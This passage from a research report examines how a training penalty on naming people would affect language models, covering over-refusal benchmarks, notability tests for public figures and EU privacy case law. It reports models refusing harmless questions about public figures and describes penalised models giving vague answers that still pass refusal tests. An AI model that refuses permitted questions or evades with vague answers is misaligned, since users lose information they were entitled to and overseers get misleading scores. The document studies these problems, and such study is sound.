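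The number of names in a text didn't explain the difference. The RGB texts contained about 79 labelled items on average, and the texts in MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, contained about 67, yet no model lost more than 0.03 on MuSR. Numbered labels are probably enough to follow who did what in a story, but not to connect a question to facts about a real person or place.

The type of replacement also mattered. GPT-4o mini scored 0.73 on the original MuSR questions and 0.70 with numbered labels. It scored 0.58 when every item of the same type got the same label, and 0.52 when one marker replaced every item. If this carries over to a model's own answers, role descriptions that distinguish people ("the president", "the Speaker") would do less harm than vague phrases such as "a politician". Telling the model that the text was anonymised made no noticeable difference.

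An older study found a similar pattern. Pal, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Data Sanitization on Language Models*, used spaCy to redact people, places, organisations, dates and several other kinds of detail. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy at telling whether a film review was positive barely changed, from 95.8% before redaction to 95.5% after. On DROP, which asks questions that require reasoning about a passage, its score fell from 92.1% to 54.2%. On puzzles about tracking five objects as people swap them, it fell from 100% to 8.8%.

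When Pal and colleagues left people's names in those puzzles but still redacted places, organisations and dates, the score went back up to 95%. This is the clearest result in either study for people's names alone, although the people are invented and the puzzles are impossible to follow without some way to tell the people apart.

Pal and colleagues also trained two small models on redacted text. They fine-tuned one of them, BART, to find answers in Wikipedia passages from the SQuAD dataset. It scored 74.9 with ordinary training and test data and 57.7 when spaCy had redacted both. They did not try redacted training data with ordinary test questions because they saw no real-world use for that combination. It is the combination most like a privacy penalty, in which a model learns to leave names out and users then ask it about named people.

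None of these experiments used a privacy penalty in training. Masking takes information away from the model, while a penalty leaves its knowledge in place and changes what it tends to write. Both studies also removed much more than people's names. In a question about solar eclipses, Deußer and colleagues' tool replaced the Earth and the Sun with location labels, and the model got the answer wrong. The results suggest that names matter far more in questions about facts and documents than in judgements about the general meaning of a text, but they can't show how much a given λ would reduce performance.

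### Do models already refuse questions about public figures?

Some models have refused harmless questions that sounded like requests for private data. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. Twenty-five cover privacy questions about public people and organisations, such as Queen Elizabeth II's date of birth or the address of the White House. Another 25 ask for the private details of fictional characters. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) introduces a successor, XSB, with the same two categories of 25 prompts each. The table combines full and partial refusals.

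| Model | Test | Public people and organisations | Fictional characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with its original system prompt | XSTest | 12% | 80% |
| Llama 2 without it | XSTest | 4% | 44% |
| GPT-4 | XSTest | 12% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B | XSTest | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | XSB | 0% | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 | XSB | 0% | 16% |
| Qwen2-VL | XSB | 8% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | XSB | 8% | 80% |

Llama 2 refused three of the 25 prompts, or 12%. One asked where Rishi Sunak's office was, at a time when he was the UK's prime minister and worked at 10 Downing Street. Röttger and colleagues thought the model had put too much weight on what the question asked for and too little on whom it was about. More generally, they attribute such refusals to "lexical overfitting", in which a model reacts to certain words without accounting for the whole sentence. A model trained with a detector that reacts only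 to the form of a name might well learn to do something similar.

Newer models refuse fewer harmless prompts. *FalseReject* (2025) reports refusal rates of 7.2% to 17.6% across all of XSTest for eight models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In August 2026, Jordan gave prompts from XSTest and nine other public test suites to six more recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The resulting paper, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), describes the classic over-refusal suites as close to saturated, meaning the models refused few of their harmless prompts. Neither study gives a separate rate for public figures, but a current model probably refuses very few harmless prompts about them before penalised training, so an increase afterwards would be easy to see.

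XSTest would not detect vagueness, though. Röttger and colleagues count any direct attempt to answer as full compliance, even if it is inaccurate or irrelevant, so "A Democrat from Arkansas" would pass. A model could stop naming public figures and still keep a perfect score.

The same gap affects training methods that guard against refusals. *InvThink* (2025) uses GRPO to make models safer and tries a version of the reward that subtracts 0.3 when the model refuses a safe prompt. It compares results with and without this deduction on XSTest, a useful precedent for measuring over-refusal in reinforcement learning. In the four-answer example, however, the deduction would apply only to the refusal, so vague answers would still earn more reward than correct ones whenever λ was above 0.6.

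### A test that would measure the loss

A developer could measure the damage directly by asking the model matched questions about public and private people before and after training. One pair might ask for the address of a prime minister's official residence and the home address of a private tenant. XSTest contains similar pairs, in which Röttger and colleagues changed each safe prompt as little as possible to make it unsafe.

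Models know much less about private people, so a fair comparison should supply the facts. Each question could come with a short document containing the answer. The private people and their documents should be invented, to avoid exposing anyone. The test would also need three other sets of questions:

- questions about public figures with no document, to check what the model will say from memory;
- questions whose answers are cities, dates or objects, to catch a general decline in ability;
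- requests in which a private person's name is harmless, such as signing the user's own letter.

The developer would then train two copies of the same model on the same data, one with λ set to zero and one with the penalty. Training changes a model in many ways, so a before-and-after comparison of the penalised copy alone would blame the penalty for too much or too little. The loss on public figures is

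(change in correct naming without the penalty) − (change in correct naming with it)

For example, suppose that both copies start by naming the right public figure 92% of the time. After training, the unpenalised copy does so 94% of the time and the penalised one 80%, so the penalty lowered the rate by 14 points. The same calculation for the private questions shows how much the penalty protects private people. If naming falls by about as much for public people as for private ones, the model has learned to avoid names without learning anything about privacy.

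Scorers have to distinguish between refusals, vague answers, role descriptions, wrong names and missing attributions. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) did part of this in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*. They asked models to "Tell me about" 2,371 political figures, and 3.3% of the 156,486 answers were refusals. They counted silent omissions separately, by checking whether an answer left out something that most other models mentioned. A study of a privacy penalty can use a simpler comparison, since the model's own answers from before training show which names it used to include. Scorers shouldn't know which copy of the model wrote each answer.

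The test also needs far more than 25 questions per category. A developer would need about 430 questions in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 90% at the usual 5% significance level, if the two sets of results were independent. Asking both copies the same questions should reduce that number somewhat.

Repeating the test at several values of λ would check the arithmetic in this section. Before training, the developer can sample answers to each question and record how much the name adds to the task score and how often the detector flags it. The naming condition then predicts which answers will lose their names at each λ, starting with those about people the model identifies least reliably. But a model penalized for naming mayors might also stop naming presidents, even where naming them still increases the reward. Comparing the predicted omissions with the actual ones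 would show how far the effect had spread.

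## Who counts as a public figure?

A developer has to sort people into public figures and private individuals before comparing a model's answers about the two groups. If the reward exempts public figures from the privacy penalty, the developer also has to sort every name the detector marks. With 1,000 questions and 16 sampled answers to each, one pass through the training data produces 16,000 answers, too many to check by hand. The developer therefore needs a notability test, a rule for deciding whether someone is a public figure from evidence such as office held, press coverage or encyclopedia entries.

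In most of these tests, after the detector marks a name in the answer, another program would identify the person by matching the name to a database entry, a step known as entity linking. The test would then look up some fact about that person and return "public" or "private", and the reward would drop the penalty for anyone public. Dorn and colleagues suggested using entity linking on tweets to find well-known people whose names don't need masking.

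Four hypothetical people show how the tests differ:

- the head of state of a large country;
- the mayor of a town of 3,000 people;
- a singer who fills stadiums in northern Nigeria, with plenty of press in Hausa and almost none in English;
- a woman who survived a kidnapping that led to several hundred news stories, and who has never spoken to a reporter.

A good test would count the head of state, the mayor and the singer as public, at least in their public roles, and the kidnapping victim as private. The table shows how each test would probably classify them, based on how the test works, since nobody seems to have compared the tests on real people.

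| Test | Head of state | Mayor | Singer | Kidnapping victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office or role, from a database | Public | Often private | Often private | Private |
| Own article in English Wikipedia | Public | Usually private | Often private | Usually private |
| Biography in at least 15 languages | Public, if the list is current | Private | Private | Private |
| Number of English news stories | Public | Private | Private | Public |
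| Verified Twitter account, as of 2018 | Public | Uncertain | Probably public | Private |
| Recognition by a language model | Public | Usually private | Uncertain | Often public |

### Office or role

A widely used definition comes from the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union. Its *Right to privacy* (1998), also known as Resolution 1165, defines public figures as people "holding public office and/or using public resources", as well as anyone with a public role in politics, business, the arts, sport or "any other domain".

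The EU's data-protection authorities reused this definition in their 2014 guidelines on delisting (removing search results about a person). According to the law firm Fieldfisher's *Interpreting right to be forgotten*, the guidelines describe public figures as people whose public functions or commitments bring some media exposure. The guidelines treat "a role in public life" as a broader category, which can include public officials, business people and members of regulated professions. That role is one of 13 criteria in the guidelines, and the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Article 29 Working Party Issues Guidelines on Implementation of "Google Spain" Judgment* notes that no single criterion settles a case.

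A pipeline could apply the definition by looking up the person's occupation and offices in Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database of structured facts. Such sorting already works automatically for people with entries. Chen, Mendes and colleagues (2023), in *Can Language Models Be Instructed to Protect Personal Information?*, used Wikidata to group people by citizenship, age, occupation and public position. They chose those attributes partly because the data made them easy to identify.

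The definition classifies all four people well, but the lookup doesn't. The mayor holds public office and the singer works in the arts, yet the lookup will label both as private if nobody has entered them in the database. It will also treat a one-term mayor as public for life if it ignores when terms end, or a president as private the day after leaving office if it counts only current offices.

A developer could instead give the definition to a judge model and let it decide who counts, but the wording is loose for that purpose. Read literally, "using public resources" could describe anyone with a state pension, and "any other domain" leaves room to argue that the victim of a famous crime has a role in public life. The judge would need worked examples of people who don't count.

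### An encyclopedia entry

Checking for a Wikipedia article is easier, because volunteer editors have already decided who is notable enough for one. Under Wikipedia's notability guideline, a person generally needs in-depth coverage in reliable, independent sources. Extra guidelines for particular subjects describe people who probably have such coverage. Editors may still delete or merge such a person's article if they can't find enough of it.

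These rules would usually exclude the small-town mayor. An editor on Wikipedia's talk page on the notability of people quoted the guideline for politicians, under which major local politicians with significant press coverage are presumed notable, but "just being an elected local official" doesn't guarantee notability.

The singer might not have an article either, despite her fame. Peoples Gazette's *Why do many Nigerians fail the Wikipedia notability criteria?* (2023) reported that articles about popular people in Nigeria, including celebrities, are often deleted. A pipeline that checks every language edition might find her in the Hausa one, but one that checks only English will miss people whom English-language sources cover poorly.

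The rules work better for the kidnapping victim. Under Wikipedia's notability guideline for people, a crime victim who doesn't already have an article gets one only if they played a large role in a well-documented historic event and persistent coverage gave that role significant attention. Most victims don't meet this standard. Their names may still appear in an article about the crime, and Wikipedia often redirects searches for a person's name to the article about the event. A program that follows redirects could mistake the article about the kidnapping for a biography of the woman.

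Matching by name alone is even riskier. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), a study of how models use remembered facts about people, took its public figures from Wikipedia and Wikidata, and screened its invented control names against Wikidata to exclude notable people. This screening is sensible because a mistaken match only removes one control name. In a privacy penalty, the same mistake would exempt a private person who shares a name with someone in Wikidata.

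The existence of a Wikipedia article about someone also doesn't mean that every fact about them is suitable to disclose. The notability guidelines determine whether the person should have an article, while a separate policy on biographies of living persons governs what it may contain. Under that policy, editors should write conservatively, respect the subject's privacy and consider possible harm, and they must immediately remove contentious claims with poor sources. So when a fact about a notable person is missing from Wikipedia, editors may have left it out deliberately. A pipeline that treats an article as permission to disclose anything about its subject applies the notability guidelines but ignores the policy on biographies.

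### A fixed list of famous people

A developer who wants only undisputed public figures can use a stricter criterion, such as having Wikipedia biographies in at least 15 languages. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* took its list of 48,000 well-known people from Pantheon 2020, a dataset of people who met that criterion. The paper used the list to count celebrity mentions in CommonPool, but a pipeline could easily use it as an allow list to exempt people from protection.

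The kidnapping victim would almost never qualify, because the list is designed to leave out private people. The mayor would not qualify either, and the singer probably wouldn't. A threshold based on languages measures international interest, which favours footballers and film actors over people who matter greatly in one country. In CommonPool, most samples that mentioned someone on the list mentioned a celebrity from the United States or the United Kingdom. This may reflect the dataset more than the list, but a detector used on English text would face a similar imbalance.

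A fixed list also goes out of date. If someone little known in 2020 has since become a head of state, the model would lose reward for naming that person until the developer updated the list. The opposite error appears more slowly. People who return to private life are rarely removed from such a list, so the model could still name them without penalty.

Shared names are harder to fix. The CommonPool researchers dropped names that were also designer brands, and names such as "50 Cent" that can also mean something else. This reduced false matches in their count, but training with an allow list that omitted the same names would penalise the model for naming those celebrities. The remaining names can still belong to several people. The search found 45,829 of them in about 113,000 samples, or roughly 2.5 samples per name. With so few samples per name, one or two mentions of a private namesake could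 make up much of a name's count.

### News coverage and page views

Counting news stories or Wikipedia page views gives everyone a number, so a developer can choose any threshold. *When the Text Is Silent* used page views to help select its public figures. Such counts work well for choosing obvious examples from the top of a ranking, but a developer who trains with a penalty also has to classify the people near the threshold.

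A test that only counts news stories about a person does worst on someone like a kidnapping victim. Suppose an archive has 400 stories about her, nearly all from the same three weeks, and 60 about a mayor, spread over four years. A threshold of 100 stories would wrongly classify the victim as public and the mayor as private.

Wikipedia's editors have dealt with the same problem. Under the site's notability guideline, as quoted on the notability talk page, brief bursts of news coverage may not be enough to show notability. Under its guideline for events, coverage of a violent crime doesn't always justify an article, because news organisations and encyclopedias choose what to cover by different criteria.

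A pipeline could apply this idea by counting the months in which at least one story about a person appeared. The victim might score 2 and the mayor 35, and a threshold of 12 would classify both correctly. But a trial, an appeal, a documentary and a few anniversaries would each add to the victim's total, and she could eventually pass the threshold without having done anything public.

It may help to ask whether the person wanted the attention. Wikipedia's page on low-profile individuals describes them as people whom reliable sources have covered although they didn't seek it, often because of a single event. The page lists giving a scheduled interview to a notable publication as one sign of a high-profile person. A program could search for interviews, but a victim who gives one to help the police find her kidnapper hasn't chosen a public life. Even Wikipedia's editors often misapply the term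 "low-profile individual", according to the same page.

None of this helps the singer if the archive contains only English news. The pipeline could rank people separately within each language, so that someone near the top of the Hausa ranking counts as well known. But small archives produce unreliable rankings. A private person named in three stories might rank high in a language with little online news, and would then lose protection because of where she lives.

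### Verified accounts

Dorn and colleagues used Twitter verification, which was practical because their data already recorded it. By that standard, the head of state would count as a public figure and the singer probably would too, but the mayor might not have an account, let alone a verified one.

Using one test for several kinds of information can leave private details in the text. Nightjar removed phone numbers and email addresses from a tweet only if the account was not verified. That makes sense for a company's helpline, but it would also leave in a private number that a celebrity had posted by mistake.

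A developer couldn't rely on Twitter's ordinary blue badge to identify public figures today. The company, now called X, sells the badge with a subscription, so it no longer shows that the company has judged someone to be of public interest.

### Recognition by the model

The easiest test is to ask a language model whether it knows the person. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a version of this test in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, while building a benchmark of advice about real photographs. They told a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to remove pictures showing the identifiable face of a private individual but keep pictures of any well-known public figure "whom you can reasonably recognize or name".

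The prompt works on images, but a text pipeline could use the same rule for names. It would handle the head of state easily. For the other three, the result would depend on the model's training data, where the kidnapping victim may well have appeared more often than the mayor.

Sun and colleagues make the filter more permissive by also instructing the model to keep news photos and any image where it can't tell whether the person is private. A news photo of the kidnapping victim would pass even if the model had no information about her, and so would many pictures of people it couldn't identify. That may be tolerable when the aim is to collect some usable photographs. But a privacy penalty that exempted every uncertain case would leave most private people unprotected, because a model is uncertain about nearly all of them.

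#### What PrivQA found

The best-known evidence on recognition and privacy comes from PrivQA, a benchmark Chen and colleagues released in 2023. It contains 4,678 text questions and 2,000 image questions. To avoid exposing private people, it uses public figures with information on Wikipedia as stand-ins. The model receives an instruction to protect a group, such as Italian citizens, and should decline questions about its members while answering questions about everyone else.

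In the method that worked best, the model answered the question, checked whether the question or answer concerned a protected person, and then reconsidered its decision when asked "Are you sure?" Chen and colleagues compared how often it correctly declined with how many monthly views each person's Wikipedia page received. The rate fell from 80% for the best-known people to 20% for the least-known with GPT-3.5, and from 100% to 60% with GPT-4.

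The likely reason is that a model can't apply a rule about Italians to someone it doesn't know is Italian. Chen and colleagues saw this as a privacy problem, since private people appear less often in training data and so may get the least protection. Even the least-known people in PrivQA have more of a public record than most private individuals, so the results might be worse for people with no record at all.

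When GPT-3.5 was instructed to protect certain populations, its answers about everyone else scored 13% lower on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. A privacy penalty might similarly worsen answers about public figures, although this drop came from a prompt and not from training.

PrivQA's models had to recognise people to protect them, so obscure people lost protection. A penalty that exempts only people the model or judge recognises would instead keep penalising answers about obscure public figures such as the mayor. It might also wrongly exempt the kidnapping victim, because the more stories about her the model was trained on, the more likely it is to treat her as public.

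#### Later work

The comparison by popularity used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old, and no later study seems to have repeated it on current models. The basic explanation still appears in newer research. Staufer (2025) notes in *What Should LLMs Forget?* that models often group rarely mentioned people together, which limits how well they can reconstruct details unique to one person.

But models can also produce a good deal of information about people who aren't famous. PPC Land's *Your name tells GPT-4o more about you than you think* (2026) reported on an audit by researchers at TU Berlin and Columbia University, with three user studies and 458 EU residents. The tested models consistently generated accurate personal information about everyday users. Some of this could be guesswork, since a name may suggest someone's gender or nationality. Even so, a pipeline that counts a few correct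 statements as recognition could classify many ordinary people as public figures.

Other researchers have continued to use people with Wikipedia entries as stand-ins for people who need protection. In *Learning to Refuse*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues introduced a dataset of questions about 2,492 people from Wikipedia to test whether a model can unlearn facts about specific individuals. This is a reasonable way to test unlearning without exposing private people. But a developer who reused the dataset to train a model to protect privacy in general would teach it to withhold facts about people with encyclopedia entries.

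#### Why recognition is circular

If a privacy penalty exempts anyone the model recognises, a private person loses protection once the model has memorised enough to recognise them. This mistake would be most common for the private people the model could reveal the most about.

In the Enron experiment, DeepSeek-V3.1 went from recalling 31 workplace email addresses to 74. A penalty that treated people as public whenever the model could state a correct fact about them, including an email address, would have reclassified another 43 employees as public during training, although nothing about their lives had changed. The penalty would therefore have weakened as the model leaked more addresses.

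A separate judge model, kept fixed during training, would stop the definition from drifting in this way. It wouldn't remove the circularity, because most large models are trained on much of the same web text. If a kidnapping victim's name was widely reported, it is probably in the judge's training data too. A model's knowledge is more useful for identifying which person an answer refers to, while evidence from outside the model determines whether that person is public.

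### Combining the evidence

The EU's delisting guidelines use several criteria, which suggests a better approach than looking for a single perfect measure. A pipeline could do something similar by checking first for a public office or role, then for sustained coverage in any language. It could treat someone known only for a single event as private unless there is other evidence of a public role. With good data, this rule would classify all four people correctly. The mayor would qualify through office, the singer would qualify through years of coverage in Hausa, and the victim wouldn't qualify.

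Getting good data is the difficult part. Election results and town websites would cover many mayors, and news archives in more languages would cover more singers, but a developer would have to collect these sources and keep them current. Some training questions don't need this data because they state the person's role. If the question is "Who is the mayor of this town?" and the reference answer comes from a reliable source, the pipeline doesn't need to look up the mayor in a database.

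The developer also has to choose a default for people when there is no evidence either way. Treating them as private will penalise some correct answers about local officials and regional celebrities, but treating them as public will exempt nearly everyone who has never been in the news. Since most people have no office, no Wikipedia article and little or no press coverage, the private default is much safer for them. Its errors would fall mainly on lesser-known public figures, so a developer who chooses it should include plenty of mayors and regional singers when measuring those errors.

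## What does data-protection law allow to be said about public figures?

Some developers expect the law to settle who may be named. *Adaptive PII Mitigation Framework for Large Language Models* (Asthana, Mahindru and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM tool that finds and masks personal data in text. The tool can take account of "GDPR exemptions for public figures" when it decides whether to flag, mask or keep a name. If the GDPR had such an exemption, a developer could run a notability test, drop the privacy penalty for everyone who passed, and cite the law as the reason.

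The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) has no general exemption for public figures, so a president has the same rights under it as anyone else. Her public role matters mostly when someone has to weigh her privacy against other people's right to information, and the result can differ from one fact about her to the next.

Asthana and colleagues come closer to this elsewhere in the paper, where they write that a public figure's name may not need anonymising if a legitimate interest justifies its use, but may need masking next to sensitive details. Yet in their demonstration, the tool masks the name and birth date of James Harris Simons, a well-known investor and mathematician. Simons died in 2024, and the GDPR doesn't cover dead people, although EU countries may make their own rules about them. Many of the people in history questions, such as Einstein, are also dead,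 so the GDPR gives developers no reason to penalise their names.

### Five provisions and one politician

Suppose that a chatbot answers questions about the finance minister of an EU country. Five provisions of the GDPR do most of the work.

Article 4(1) defines personal data as any information about a person who can be identified, even indirectly. The minister's name, her votes on tax bills and her knee surgery all qualify. So does a statement about "the country's finance minister", because only one person holds that post. A model that learned from the penalty to replace names with role descriptions would therefore still disclose personal data.

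Article 6 of the GDPR requires a legal basis for every use of personal data and lists six. Consent is only one of them, so Asthana and colleagues are wrong to say that the GDPR requires explicit consent for using publicly available personal data. For a chatbot's answers, the most likely basis is Article 6(1)(f), which covers "legitimate interests". The developer has to identify an interest, either its own or a user's, and show that using the data is necessary for it. The rights and interests of the person concerned must not outweigh that interest.

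This is easy for a question about how the minister voted on a tax bill. Users have an interest in knowing what their government does, nobody can describe her vote without identifying her, and she took a job in which votes are public. She is just as famous when the question is about her home address, but users' interest in government hardly makes it necessary to disclose the address, and a hostile stranger might turn up at her door.

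Even where this basis applies, the minister can object under Article 21 for reasons specific to her situation. The developer must then stop processing her data unless it shows compelling grounds that override hers.

Article 9 sets a stricter rule for data that reveals a person's health, religion, ethnic origin, sexual orientation, political opinions and a few other things. It prohibits using such data unless an exception applies. One exception, in Article 9(2)(e), covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". Someone who runs for office as a party's candidate has made her party membership public, but this exception doesn't cover a diagnosis that a hospital employee leaked, even if many newspapers print it.

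A model asked who was US president in 1995 could answer "Bill Clinton", which reveals nothing on the Article 9 list. It could also answer "a Democrat from Arkansas", which still identifies him and also reveals his political opinions. Both answers are acceptable because Clinton made his party membership public himself, but a penalty on names would favour the one with the more sensitive kind of data.

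Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances, for example when a company no longer needs it. Under Article 17(3)(a), this right doesn't apply "to the extent that" processing the data is necessary for exercising freedom of expression and information. A minister probably couldn't make a chatbot developer remove her voting record. But she might still be able to make it remove her address, because the exception covers only data needed for freedom of expression and information.

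Article 85 requires EU countries to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression in their own laws. They must provide exemptions for journalism and for academic, artistic and literary expression where necessary. A newspaper may therefore be free to print facts about the minister that another company may not use. The exemptions depend on why the information is used, so a reporter can rely on one in a story about an unknown citizen, but an advertiser can't rely on one to exploit a president's medical history. They also differ between countries, so the rules for the same answer could depend on which country's law applies to the developer.

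### How the EU's highest court treats a public role

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has developed its approach mainly in cases about search engines. In these cases, as with a chatbot, a user types someone's name and a company's software returns information that other people published.

The leading case is the CJEU's *Google Spain SL v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos*, from 2014. A search for Mario Costeja González's name led to newspaper announcements, published 16 years before the ruling, about a property auction connected with his social security debts. The court held that a person's rights override, as a rule, both the search company's economic interest and the public's interest in finding the information by searching for the name, unless there are particular reasons, "such as the role played by the data subject in public life". The court saw no such reason here,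 although it left the final finding to the Spanish court. Costeja González could therefore require Google to remove the links, even if the newspaper's pages were lawful and stayed online.

The starting point thus favours the individual, but evidence of a public role can shift the balance. This is consistent with treating unknown people as private by default. The court was particularly worried about search results because they assemble scattered facts into a profile. A chatbot that answers "Tell me about this person" writes the profile itself, so the court's concern probably applies to it at least as strongly.

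In *GC and Others* (Case C-136/17, 2019), the CJEU held that the special rules on sensitive data also apply to search engines. When someone asks a search engine to remove a link to such data, the search engine must check whether keeping the link is "strictly necessary" to protect other users' freedom of information. The person's public role still counts in favour of keeping the link, but the standard is stricter than for other personal data.

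Under the same judgment, a search engine has to carry out this check only after a request, not before linking to each page. The court based this on a search engine's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". A chatbot developer's are different because its own model writes the text and the developer can train or filter that model beforehand, so a court might expect more of the developer. But a privacy penalty that applies before anyone has complained is already more cautious than the rule for search engines.

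*GC and Others* also matters for questions about trials. Article 10 of the GDPR restricts the use of data about criminal convictions and offences, and the CJEU held that this includes reports of an investigation or trial even if the court never found the person guilty. For old reports, a search engine has to consider:

- how serious the offence was and how the case ended;
- how much time has passed;
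- whether the person has a public role, and how they have behaved before;
- how much interest the public still has in the case when the request arrives;
- what the publication contains, how it presents the case and how it affects the person.

If the link stays, the search engine must still put links to up-to-date information first, so that its results reflect the current legal position. A chatbot would make the equivalent mistake if it said that the minister stood trial for fraud but left out her acquittal. That answer could be entirely true, and a name detector would treat it the same as one that included the acquittal.

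The European Law Blog's *GC & others vs CNIL and Google* (2019) points out that, even after the judgment, nobody has said which exception to the ban on processing sensitive data Google had been relying on. The court referred to "substantial public interest", but Article 9(2)(g) allows that exception only on the basis of EU or national law. A chatbot developer has the same problem whenever its chatbot describes a politician's health or religion and the politician didn't make that information public.

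### When the information is wrong

A person's public role does much less to justify an inaccurate answer about them. The CJEU decided *TU and RE v Google* (Case C-460/20) in 2022. According to the court's press release, *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* (2022), two managers of a group of investment companies wanted Google to remove links to articles that criticised the group's investment model and, they said, contained false claims. They also objected to small photos of themselves in the image results.

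The CJEU accepted that people with a public role must tolerate more, since they are "inevitably and knowingly exposed to public scrutiny". But if a significant part of the information is inaccurate, the right to inform and to be informed no longer counts in favour of keeping it. The person requesting removal must show that the inaccuracy is manifest, using evidence they could reasonably be expected to find, but they don't need a court ruling against the publisher first. The court also distinguished factual claims from value judgements, which can't be proved or disproved.

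Language models produce false statements about real people, so accuracy matters more for them than for a list of links. The privacy group noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI about the accuracy of a public figure's date of birth. A penalty on names does not distinguish true statements from false ones. A model would receive the same penalty for writing that a minister resigned whether or not she had, although the false statement should lower the task score if the grader checks that fact.

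The court was just as concerned about removing too much. It held that a search engine doesn't have to investigate facts that the request fails to support. Otherwise, it might delist pages "quasi-systematically" to avoid checking them, and useful information would become hard to find. Training a model with a flat penalty on names has a similar effect, because the developer avoids judging each disclosure and users have more trouble learning about public figures.

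The CJEU held that a search engine must judge a small photo in its results by the photo's informative value and any text displayed directly beside it, without considering the article it came from. A chatbot can similarly remove context by repeating one private detail from a long investigation into a minister's finances. Including that detail might be justified in the full investigation but not in an answer that contains nothing else.

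### The criteria from Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg is separate from the EU. It applies the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life in Article 8 and freedom of expression in Article 10. The CJEU gives the corresponding EU rights the same meaning, so how the Strasbourg court balances the two also affects how judges read the GDPR.

The European Court of Human Rights set out its main criteria for balancing privacy against freedom of expression in two judgments of February 2012. *Axel Springer AG v. Germany* concerned a ban on reporting a well-known television actor's arrest and conviction for a drug offence. The court found that the ban violated the publisher's freedom of expression. *Von Hannover v. Germany (No. 2)*, decided the same day, concerned magazine photos of Princess Caroline of Monaco on holiday. The court found that the German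 courts had not violated her right to private life by refusing to ban one of the photos.

The CJEU now uses the same criteria when it interprets the GDPR:

- whether the publication contributes to a debate of public interest;
- how well known the person is;
- the subject of the report;
- the person's earlier conduct;
- the content, form and consequences of the publication;
- how the publisher obtained the information, and whether it is true.

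The European Audiovisual Observatory also lists the severity of the sanction. This matters when a court reviews a ban or a fine, but it has no clear equivalent in a single chatbot answer.

Fame is only one of the criteria. The court called the contribution to a debate of general interest the "initial and essential criterion", as quoted in the chambers 5RB's case note *Axel Springer AG v Germany*. The criteria also affect one another. Ó Fathaigh (2012), in *Grand Chamber seeks to clarify balancing of Article 10 and Article 8*, explains that the court treated the actor's arrest and conviction as public judicial facts, but said the public's interest in such facts could vary with how well known the person was. An actor's arrest might therefore be reportable even if the same arrest of a less well-known person would not be.

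The court gives political reporting particularly strong protection. In a second *Axel Springer* case, which Inforrm (2014) summarises, it applied the same criteria to an article about Gerhard Schröder, the former German chancellor. The subject was of great general interest, and the court held that the German courts had not shown a pressing need to put his reputation first.

A Belgian court ordered the publisher of *Le Soir* to remove a driver's full name from an old article in its online archive about a fatal road accident he had caused. The European Court of Human Rights (2023) accepted that order, although the article had been lawful when it first appeared. The public could still read about the accident, but a search for the driver's name would no longer find the article. This is a rare case of a court endorsing what a privacy penalty teaches a model to do, which is to tell the story without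 the name. But the reasons depended on the driver being a private person and the event being old, so they wouldn't apply to a serving minister.

### Applying the criteria to a minister's illness

Now suppose the finance minister has cancer, and a user asks the chatbot why she missed the budget debate. Her health is sensitive data under Article 9, so holding public office doesn't by itself make every answer acceptable. The table gives four possible answers and a likely result for each. The results are interpretations of the criteria, since no court has decided these examples.

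| What the answer discloses | What matters most | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| She is on medical leave until March, as she announced | She made the fact public, and it affects her work | Acceptable |
| The type of cancer, which she described in a television interview | She made the fact public, but it has less to do with her work | Probably acceptable |
| The type of cancer, which appears only in a stolen hospital record | She kept it private, and someone obtained it unlawfully | Unacceptable |
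| She is too ill to run the ministry, according to newspapers; she denies it | The public interest is strong, but she didn't disclose it and it may be untrue | Uncertain |

All four answers are about the same famous person, so neither a simple name detector nor an allow list of politicians could tell them apart.

In the first answer, the public interest is in whether someone can do an important job. *Von Hannover (No. 2)* gives some support for this. The German courts refused to ban one photo, which appeared with an article about the illness of Prince Rainier, then Monaco's ruler, and how his family behaved during it. The Strasbourg court accepted that his illness was a matter of general interest. That didn't make everything about the family a matter of general interest, and the German courts had banned other holiday photos that served only to entertain.

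The second answer depends more on the minister's earlier conduct. By discussing her cancer on television, she brought it within the exception for data that she manifestly made public. This lifts only the Article 9 ban. As the CJEU explained in *GC and Others*, the other conditions for lawful use still apply, and she could still object on grounds relating to her situation. The exception also covers only what she said in the interview, so it wouldn't justify guessing her prognosis or naming the hospital treating her.

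The fourth answer is the hardest. If she really can't work, voters have a strong claim to know, and her denial could itself be newsworthy. If the reports are false, an answer that repeats them as fact has no claim to protection. A careful answer could say that several newspapers have reported concerns about her ability to work and that she denies them. That would be more accurate but would still spread sensitive information that she didn't choose to disclose. A newspaper's lawyer would study the evidence behind the reports before deciding, but a reward is computed only from the text of the answer and whatever context the developer supplies.

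The result can also change as time passes. Suppose the minister recovers, leaves politics and returns to teaching. Twenty years later, a historian might still need to know that her illness delayed a budget, but a parent looking her up as a teacher would have little need to. The CJEU held in *Google Spain* that accurate data, lawfully processed at first, can become irrelevant or excessive over time. A training example labelled acceptable one year may therefore need a different label later.

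### What California and India leave out

The GDPR defines personal data broadly and then balances interests. The California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's general privacy law for businesses, instead excludes some information from its definition. Under section 1798.140(v)(2) of the state's Civil Code, personal information doesn't include "publicly available information" or "lawfully obtained, truthful information that is a matter of public concern".

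Information is publicly available if it lawfully comes from government records, or if a business reasonably believes that the person or widely distributed media lawfully made it available to the general public. It also qualifies if it comes from someone to whom the person disclosed it without restricting the audience. Biometric data, such as face measurements, does not qualify if a business collects it without the person's knowledge.

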